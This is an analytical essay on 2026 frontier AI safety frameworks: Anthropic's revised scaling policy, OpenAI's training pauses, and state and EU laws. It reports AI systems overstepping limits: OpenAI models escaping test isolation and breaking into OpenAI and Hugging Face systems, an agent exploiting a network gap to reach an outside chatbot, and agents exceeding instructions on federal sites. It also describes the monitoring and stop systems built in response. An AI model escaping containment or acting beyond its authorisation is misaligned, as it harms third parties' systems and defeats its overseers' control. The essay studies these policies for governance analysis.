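Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

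The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarizes both lists.

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
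| A model helps expert teams make new weapons that could do far more harm than COVID-19 | Extend these protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same case for well-funded teams, probably with SL4 security |
| AI systems with access to sensitive work could sabotage it | Report on their abilities, how it monitors them and the level of risk | Make a strong case that they won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
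| AI automates or greatly speeds up AI research | Research stronger security, monitor all important AI development, test alignment and publish reports with outside review | Make a strong case that neither states nor insiders can misuse or steal the models, and that the models don't have dangerous goals |

In the first and third rows, Anthropic itself expects to meet the industry standard. In the last row, where it thinks the danger is greatest, it says it can't guarantee safety on its own, so the two lists differ most there.

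An appendix still contains a conditional promise to delay. It applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate or greatly speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that case and Anthropic can't yet match them.

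Neither condition is likely to hold during a close race. In November 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that leading American developers were rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has promised no delay if one competitor is close behind and careless, a case the old promise covered, at least before version 2. The change also reverses the default. Under the old escape clause, Anthropic had to meet the full standard unless it could point to a dangerous rival. Now it has to delay only if it has strong evidence about its rivals' models or their safety.

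Anthropic replaced the old promise with two new ones. It would publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models were and why it thought the benefits justified the risk. It would also keep a public roadmap of safety goals with target dates. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic grades its own progress on them and says it will try not to make them easier just because it can't meet them.

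### Karnofsky's case for achievable goals

Holden Karnofsky, who promoted if-then commitments before he joined Anthropic, has made the fullest case for the new version. He argues that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. A company's staff can plan around a safeguard they might finish in a year. If nobody knows how to meet a requirement, the staff have little idea what to work on, and the company has a reason to reinterpret the requirement when it comes due. The classifiers fit this argument, since Anthropic met a standard that was achievable with effort.

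His second argument is that if declaring a model dangerous would stop the company's work, everyone who interprets the test results has a reason to find that the model falls just below the danger threshold.

The third is that evidence of danger can stay ambiguous for a long time, as Anthropic's experience with biology suggests. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. A large trial in a real laboratory was also ambiguous, and Anthropic had more powerful models by the time such studies finished. Two weeks before version 3.0, the company said it was also getting harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest model, had crossed an important threshold for AI research.

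An invented example shows how the last two arguments combine. Suppose a company estimates that it would lose 100 units by missing a real danger. Under a strict rule, it would lose 60 units by declaring the danger, because it would have to pause, so it gains by declaring only if it thinks the chance of danger is above 60%. Under a modest rule, it would lose 10 units, because it would only have to add monitoring and publish a report, so it gains by declaring if it thinks the chance is above 10%. If the evidence leaves its estimate of that chance between 20% and 50% for two years, only the modest rule applies during that time.

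The modest rule also has a drawback in this example, because only the strict rule makes the company stop if the estimate eventually rises to 90%. The strict rule fails in the first case only because the company judges its own models. An outside body that would lose nothing from a pause could act at a much lower probability, so the argument supports taking the decision away from the company at least as well as it supports requiring less of the company when the rule is triggered. Version 3.0 similarly says that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. Until such a body exists, Karnofsky's argument is a good one for rules that a company writes for itself.

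### Whether Anthropic could take its promise back

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that people had relied on the promise. Someone might have taken a job at Anthropic, or supported the company against its critics, because they believed it would stop if its safeguards fell behind. The revision came too late for them to reconsider those choices.

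Anthropic can reply that it always called the policy a living document and that its board could change it. It did not secretly break the promise or keep it in the policy while ignoring it. But a promise to stop under pressure is worth little if the company can withdraw it as the pressure approaches. Anthropic gained whatever trust the promise brought for more than two years, and never reached the point where it would have had to stop while careless rivals continued.

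The mine ban treaty requires six months' notice of withdrawal, and the Washington Naval Treaty required two years. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect the day the company announced it. The current policy requires only that Anthropic publish a change by the day it takes effect. A notice period would have given employees, customers and governments time to respond, though it would not have made the old promise easier to keep.

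Mowshowitz's second objection, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is that the new version contains almost no meaningful commitments about which models to release. Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety, but it also decides what counts as a good argument. Under the policy, the chief executive and an officer he works with make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, have to approve a risk report only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the risks that other developers would pose anyway.

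Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, would rather a company be honest about its limits than leave commitments in place that it won't follow. They hope other developers will adopt risk reports and roadmaps, but worry that some will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. They think whether the update does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how rivals react.

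Other critics were harsher. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February decision to drop the promise to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The center counted more than 1,000 of them by November 24, according to its newsletter *AISN #86* (2026).

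The statement shows that dropping the promise contributed to a loss of trust, which is usually the only penalty a company faces for withdrawing a voluntary commitment. Losing the trust of safety researchers may make it harder for a developer to hire them, but investors don't seem to have shared the concern. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record.

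### Risk reports and the first outside review

Anthropic published its first risk report with the new policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August, which fits the promised schedule. The August report sets out, claim by claim, why the company thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through hidden or harmful goals, and it includes a section on the limits of that argument.

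Outside review is required if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model above the threshold for automating AI research and omits information that a reader needs to judge the risk. Anthropic had not decided that any model was above that threshold, so the August report did not clearly require a review on that ground. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access to the unredacted section on AI research.

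*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and METR over METR's review. Anthropic had written that its measures indicated that AI progress was speeding up by less than a factor of two, the level at which the threshold applies. METR calculated from the figures in the private report that the factor was 1.97. It thought the public version understated the acceleration, and that Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against that conclusion.

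The factor multiplies the rate of progress, so a small difference in the factor can make a large difference in results. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. At METR's figure of 1.97, the yearly gain would be 9^1.97, or about 76 times. Calling this "less than a factor of 2" is accurate but gives readers little idea of how close the figure is to 2.

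The review shows that an outsider with access can correct a misleading impression, but the arrangement had limits. METR published in early November, about three months after the report, whereas the policy asks reviewers to comment within 30 days when a review is compulsory. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing some of what it saw, including forecasts for future models. METR also had no power to decide that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

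### When Anthropic said it had reached the threshold

On November 10, 2026, a few days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published a separate assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic declare the threshold met if it expects progress to double.

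Anthropic declared a threshold on uncertain evidence, and earlier than it had to, when doing so did not oblige it to stop. This gives some support to Karnofsky's second argument, since Anthropic might have hesitated longer under the old policy. But a company selling shares to the public can face lawsuits if it hides an important risk from investors, so securities law may explain the filing as much as the policy does. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

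The definition of the threshold had also changed. In February it referred to a model that could compress two years of progress into one. By July Anthropic had specified that a constant overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. But the revised wording let Anthropic act on what it expected as well as what it had observed, so it could declare the threshold met early.

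The declaration came before the planned safeguards were complete. In the roadmap, Anthropic had said it was plausible that AI could dramatically accelerate research as soon as early 2027, and that it expected to have met most of its goals by then. As of November, the goals for monitoring its AI development and investigating attacks were due in January 2027, and the largest security goal was not due until July. Version 2.2 had a similar threshold and barred Anthropic from training or deploying a model that crossed it without the required safeguards, unless Anthropic used the escape clause. The new policy lets Anthropic continue while it finishes the safeguards.

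That isn't yet a failure of the modest version, because the declaration was about future models, and the safeguards might be ready before those models are. The next risk report, due by February 2027, will be a better test. Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes outside review, so skipping that review would be hard to reconcile with the policy.

### Which roadmap goals Anthropic met

Anthropic keeps a dated log of changes to its roadmap. The table gives the original target date of each main goal and the goal's status on October 19, 2026.

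| Goal | Original target | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Try out AI research under extreme security | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30, then "broadly achieved" without matching physical security |
| Publish a set of policy proposals | July 1, 2026 | Met, in Anthropic's view, by its Advanced AI Framework |
| Check that its training and models follow its published principles | October 1, 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
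| Find weaknesses in its safeguards better than outside testers do | January 1, 2027 | Finished on October 6, 2026 |
| Investigate attacks automatically | January 1, 2027 | Not yet due |
| Record and monitor all important AI development | January 1, 2027 | Not yet due |
| Complete most of a list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Not yet due, with two areas added |

Anthropic also started two security research projects and wrote an internal report on how long to keep user data for safety purposes, which met two early goals that almost any company could have met.

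The goal on finding weaknesses was harder. Anthropic had only moderate confidence of reaching it because it was a research problem, according to the company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The company built an automated system and compared it with outsiders competing for cash rewards to get past its biological weapons safeguards. In 24 comparisons, covering eight questions and three generations of safeguards, the system beat the best human entry 23 times and tied once. It took a day or two, while the contests took weeks or months. This is good evidence that achievable goals can produce real work, though Anthropic judged the result itself and had not yet published a full account.

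Anthropic did less well on the goal it retired, which was to check its training data regularly against the published principles it calls Claude's constitution and to test its own arguments about alignment. It stopped the checks because they found nothing its existing reviews had missed, which is a sensible reason. It also admitted that it had tested its arguments less extensively than it intended. It retired the goal 18 days after the deadline and said it was still thinking about which alignment goals would be most effective.

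Anthropic had a better excuse for delaying the security trial, because it had moved the staff to a broader security project that it considered more urgent. But in the same note, the company doubted that it could feasibly isolate its networks within one or two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. The requirement for security against states still looked out of reach, as it had in February.

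Anthropic has also revised some of its new procedural promises. In February it promised to share complete risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance, so that employees could notice if the public version hid too much. In July it reduced this to at least 200 employees, with a lightly redacted version for the rest, because the company was growing and some of the material was very sensitive. Other changes strengthened oversight. The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must now disclose each redaction in the public version.

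The record supports the second half of the claim better than the White House commitments did. Anthropic kept most of its modest promises, and a few of them required real effort. But it wrote the goals, graded the results and could change either, so its score is weaker evidence than an independent one would be.

### What rivals copied

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the original policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. Governments later drew on these frameworks in laws that require developers to publish their own.

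In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) attributes this kind of imitation partly to recruitment. When candidates join because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he writes, he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down, and those companies then tend to take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this mechanism but thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He also thinks Anthropic encourages rivals to race toward more powerful AI, and that getting them to copy its safety practices doesn't make up for this.

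The need to recruit probably encourages some safety practices more than others. A rival can publish a framework or hire a safety team without falling behind, and may attract good employees as a result. A pause would delay its work, and a few extra recruits are unlikely to make up for the lost time. This may be why companies readily copied the framework while the promise to pause weakened across the industry.

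The Future of Life Institute found that other developers have also retreated from unconditional promises to pause. Anthropic's revision can't have caused all of these retreats, because OpenAI had already added a clause in April 2025 that let it adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones.

It is harder to tell whether the new policy's modest parts have spread. The nearest equivalent is the White House accord of September 2026, whose audits and timetables resemble an outside review and a short roadmap. Amodei notes that the accord also supports steps like Anthropic's decision to let outside evaluators work inside the company. But the accord doesn't require regular public risk reports, and the companies signed it at the White House, so Anthropic's example may have had little influence on it.

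### A delay that no rule required

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that gives the period as November to January. Amodei said the delay was meant to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

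Anthropic took other costly steps. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company had held back the general release of new models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of another model while it strengthened monitoring. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved.

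The policy did not require any of this, as far as its published conditions show. In it, Anthropic says only that it may pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so. So even after dropping the promise, the company held back a model whose safeguards weren't good enough, which is the situation the promise was written for. This counts against the critics' worst fear. It also complicates the claim that competing developers will follow only modest rules, since six weeks is a long delay when the leading developers are a few months apart.

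The delay may have cost Anthropic less than that comparison suggests. Its shares rose about 7% after the announcement, whereas investors might have sold if they had expected serious harm to the business. The rise is hard to interpret because rumors of a code-breaking breakthrough at Anthropic were circulating at the time. The announcement also came 12 days after the Center for AI Safety's statement, so the company may have wanted to answer its critics, although it had decided on the delay earlier.

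Rivals can't plan around a voluntary delay the way they could around a rule, even if both last six weeks, because they don't know whether Anthropic will delay again or for how long. Under the old policy, they at least knew what was supposed to make Anthropic stop. The evaluators from METR and other organizations who now work inside Anthropic may be able to check whether it keeps to the delay, but they can't make Anthropic continue it.

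Amodei still rejects a complete pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable. To slow the process by which AI models help build their successors, he wants the law to make every developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to work on the next one. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait itself.

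## OpenAI's training pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI still had a written promise to halt development, though Anthropic had removed its own. Between July and October, OpenAI paused parts of its training twice, at some cost, while its rivals mostly continued. It is less clear that the promise caused the pauses, because both followed failures to contain its own models.

### Two danger levels and a clause about rivals

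The promise is in OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It covers three abilities that could each lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI must have strong safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

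In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level.

OpenAI can therefore end the halt by writing the standards, but it must still reduce the risk sufficiently during development. It also judges its own compliance. A group of senior staff makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

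The April 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. To do this, OpenAI must judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, say publicly that it is making the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

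The last condition makes this clause better than a promise to be careful only if everyone else is. If two developers followed it, neither could let its safeguards fall below the other's, so they couldn't drag each other down. But if a third developer had almost no safeguards, both could lower theirs to slightly above its level.

There is little sign that OpenAI used the clause in 2026. By August both Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. OpenAI could therefore at least have asked whether the clause applied, but it raised its own requirements instead.

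### What OpenAI stopped, and when

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each type of work before allowing that work to resume.

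On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had Critical cyber capabilities. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many uses of Astra on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on products continued. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first Critical model.

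The second pause began on September 20, after an AI agent in training exploited a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). ChatGPT and OpenAI's API kept running. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) adds that OpenAI decided not to restart the affected run and planned a new one with more work on alignment.

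### Why it stopped

OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down in August: the Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra. It stressed that its new safeguards were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But it stopped its riskiest research immediately after the breach, weeks before it announced its concerns about Astra, so the breach evidently caused the first restrictions. What followed had more to do with the Critical threshold, since OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to Astra and to other work on cyber capabilities.

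Political pressure may have contributed to the pauses. Members of Congress were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. The White House, however, opposed a slowdown, and President Trump said in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026).

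Condon links the second pause to a different set of incidents, in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. OpenAI disclosed those incidents on September 25 and announced the pause a few hours later. But if the pause began on September 20, the public reaction to that disclosure can't have caused it, though the reaction may have affected the timing of the announcement.

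OpenAI also had a strong interest in containing its models, which had broken into its own research systems and could have exposed it to lawsuits from the companies they attacked. Much of the benefit of slowing down to fix this went to the company itself, so it was not mainly giving up a lead for the public's sake. The incidents and this self-interest probably explain most of both pauses, and the written rule explains some of the first.

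### Whether the framework required the pauses

The answer depends partly on whether OpenAI classified its models correctly. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some AI safety experts thought the models behind the Hugging Face breach might already have crossed OpenAI's red lines. If one of them was Critical, the framework required a halt at that point, unless OpenAI had already specified the necessary standards. OpenAI never rated those models Critical, and no outsider could overrule it.

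If we accept OpenAI's classification, the framework probably didn't require the first pause. In August the company thought only that Astra might be Critical. The framework calls for extreme caution and extra safeguards when a model is likely to reach that level, but it requires a halt only for models that have reached it. By September 1, when OpenAI made its decision about Astra, it had set stricter security standards and could argue that the condition for a halt no longer applied.

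The September case is harder to judge. When safeguards don't work as expected, the framework requires OpenAI to review whether they are sufficient, which is much less than stopping all training of its most capable models. But if the models in training were Critical, OpenAI also had to reduce the risk during development, and continuing to train them with a known hole in their containment might have broken that rule.

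OpenAI had not finished defining the Critical level. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in August 2026 it was still rewriting the text after Astra had nearly reached it. Anthropic had similarly postponed defining its higher safety levels. A company can adopt a strict rule more easily if it can define the rule later, but it then has to do so just as compliance becomes burdensome.

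### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research but gave no total. Fortune's outside experts estimated that the company had spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power to investigate the breach. That is a small sum for a leading AI company, but the estimate doesn't include the cost of idle researchers, delayed models or the abandoned training run.

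The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. In Gan's model of three companies competing for one prize, if OpenAI started level with its two rivals and fell 25 days behind both, its chance of winning would drop from 33.3% to 32.0%. With an illustrative prize of $1 trillion, that drop would cost OpenAI about $14 billion on average.

This estimate could be much too high or too low. Some training continued during the first pause, so OpenAI may have lost less than 25 days. But it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer than two weeks. If that set it back by three months, its chance of winning under the model would be 28.5%. The estimate depends as much on Gan's assumption about how much a lead helps as on the length of the delay.

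The new monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the model use it checks. If the computing budget for that use were fixed, the company could do about 17% less of it, the equivalent of losing 61 days a year. OpenAI can buy more computing power, so the real delay is probably smaller, but the company has still imposed a substantial and lasting burden on itself.

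Rivals had a chance to gain, at least in August. A few days before OpenAI disclosed the first pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards made it unnecessary to pause its most capable models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By late September Anthropic had also slowed somewhat. It had moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused training it considered non-essential, according to 北京商报. Anthropic delayed its next model in November.

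There is no clear sign that any rival pulled ahead because of the pauses. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a cybersecurity model, on November 5, five weeks after the second pause ended. But it may have trained much of that model before the pauses, so any delay they caused could show up in later models.

### The rules of November 2026

On November 18, OpenAI set out new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The rules divide a model's development into research, use by staff and public release, and require a safety review before each move to the next stage. If there isn't enough evidence that a model is safe, OpenAI says it may stop training the model or withhold it. The table shows the main rules, as 日本時事新聞 describes them.

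| Rule | What it requires | Who could notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| No live internet during frontier training | Three layers of isolation, which OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break | OpenAI, or outsiders if a model reaches their systems |
| Monitoring of frontier models | Checks on all frontier model activity in research and staff use | OpenAI |
| Central stop system | Model output in research ends within 35 seconds of an order | OpenAI |
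| Review before staff use | Tests of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it | OpenAI |
| Checks before public release | Published safety results, plus outside testing for the most capable models | Partly the public |

The research rules are stricter than OpenAI's practice before July. Until then, OpenAI did not monitor every training run that used tools, and some research work could reach the internet. The ban on live internet access is also unambiguous, like the ban on poison gas, because any contact with an outside website during frontier training is a breach.

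The September incident shows why response speed matters. In August, OpenAI had told its teams to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious security alert was false. On September 20, its monitors noticed the problem within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for about another two and a half hours. If this alert counted as serious, OpenAI missed the 30-minute deadline.

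The November rules deal with this delay better than the 35-second figure suggests. The 35 seconds start only when someone orders a stop, but OpenAI's monitoring system now also halts the work automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet. The central stop system doesn't depend on researchers building a stop function into each program, and if it fails, the research models also stop producing output.

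OpenAI can check whether it follows these rules much more easily than outsiders can. It can test how fast a model stops, but the public can't see the test, and OpenAI's own staff and board decide whether a model passes its reviews. The company promises to investigate every safeguard failure, even if it did no harm, and to disclose it where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, but the company's safety group settles disagreements. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, provided an outside check by publishing their own investigations after the July breach, but by then the damage had been done.

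OpenAI has proposed a stricter rule than these for the whole training process. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments of the kind that airlines and nuclear plants use. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star", so it has not yet promised to meet that standard.

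### Whether the February prediction held

In February 2026, Karnofsky predicted that no company would significantly slow down alone because of a policy like OpenAI's. The pauses don't clearly refute this. OpenAI did slow down, largely alone in August, but the two announced pauses were short, and each followed an incident that the company had its own reasons to address.

The policy may still have made a difference. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had models break into outside systems that summer. OpenAI still had a written duty to halt and paused in August, while Anthropic had dropped its promise and said it didn't need to pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the slowdown, saying "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety. The comparison is weak evidence because the companies' problems differed. OpenAI's models had also broken into the company's own infrastructure,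 whereas Anthropic attributed its incidents to misconfigured tests run with an outside partner.

OpenAI's willingness to pause would face a harder test if a safeguard took a year to build while rivals kept training. OpenAI expects to pause again, but it has argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It wants leading developers to adopt common thresholds and show that their safeguards work before passing each one. The proposal doesn't yet specify the first threshold or how a developer would pass it.

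## AI laws built on what companies already did

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote the first frontier safety frameworks without any law requiring them to. Within three years, California and the European Union required the largest developers to have them. The requirement is modest because each company still writes its own policy, but the law adds an outside enforcer.

### What companies promised in Seoul

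A summit in Seoul in May 2024 was the step between the first frameworks and the laws. Sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025, and four more companies signed later. Each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, in the AGORA database of AI policies). "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

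The companies thus accepted an easy duty to publish a policy and a harder duty to stop if necessary. Many were late even in publishing a policy. The Midas Project (2025) found that ten of the original 16 had not met every part of the promise by the deadline. It gave six of them an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. xAI had published only a draft, which it finished in August 2025.

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, and IBM and Samsung had published something less complete. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other six as having none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the companies without a framework included all three Chinese signatories.

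The promise probably still had some effect. More than half of the frameworks came out in 2025, the year of the deadline, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The promise required little new paperwork from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had published their frameworks before the summit.

Companies did worse on the harder duty of setting conditions for halting their work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists eight frameworks with such conditions for development and nine for deployment. Only six have both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. So 60% of the signatories had published a framework, but only 30% had published one with conditions for halting both kinds of work. The Future of Life Institute later found that four of those six companies had weakened or dropped their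 promises to pause. This is fairly good evidence that competitors keep the easier of two rules, since the same companies accepted both at the same time.

Many of the frameworks were also thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all 12 against 65 criteria based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. The standard is demanding for a young industry, but a company that copied the best existing framework on each criterion would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without a clear definition, it is hard for outsiders to notice if a company starts accepting more.

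### What California and New York left out

Holden Karnofsky has observed that governments find it much easier to require what AI developers already do than what none of them does yet. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, fits this pattern. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) notes that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice". New York's legislature repeated the point in *S. 8828* (New York State Senate), which amended the state's RAISE Act.

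SB 53 applies mainly to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish a framework and follow it. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, and every three months they must send the state a summary of the risks from using models internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. It doesn't set a required level of safety for models.

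Both states had considered doing so. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls SB 53 "much narrower". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53 further.

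New York's original RAISE Act contained a similar ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that its broad duties lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the March 2026 amendments removed the ban and the requirement for a yearly independent audit, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law that also covers transparency, frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

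| Rule | Safety policy | Required level of safety | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish and follow | None | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act as first signed | Publish and maintain | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act as amended, from January 2027 | Publish and follow | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU code of practice | Give to regulators and follow | Risks must be acceptable, by criteria the company writes and justifies | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (under the AI Act) |

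Karnofsky's observation better explains why New York dropped the ban than why it dropped the audit. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commission outside reviews of whether they followed their frameworks. New York therefore settled for what most leading developers did, even though a few had promised more.

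The states also added some duties that went beyond the companies' usual practice. California requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require reports within 72 hours. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These duties add paperwork but don't delay a model, so governments may be able to exceed existing practice as long as the new rules don't slow companies down.

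Most of the companies that ignored their Seoul promise are probably too small for SB 53 to cover, so the law mainly applies to developers that already had a framework. Its main effect is to bar those developers from abandoning frameworks altogether or making misleading statements about whether they follow them.

### What Europe's code adds

The EU went further with its AI Act, which places legal duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply.

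The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the text of the code's safety chapter. A company that signs the code must define measurable levels of risk, allow a safety margin, and develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The rule makes no exception for a company whose rivals are careless. On paper, it is close to the promise that Anthropic, which has signed the code, dropped in February 2026.

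The company still writes the test for what is acceptable, but it has to justify that test to the EU's AI Office. The office receives an unredacted copy of the framework and a report on each model before release. It can therefore challenge a weak test, whereas under SB 53 a company only has to describe its approach and follow it.

Most leading American developers accepted the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer is on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that they comply.

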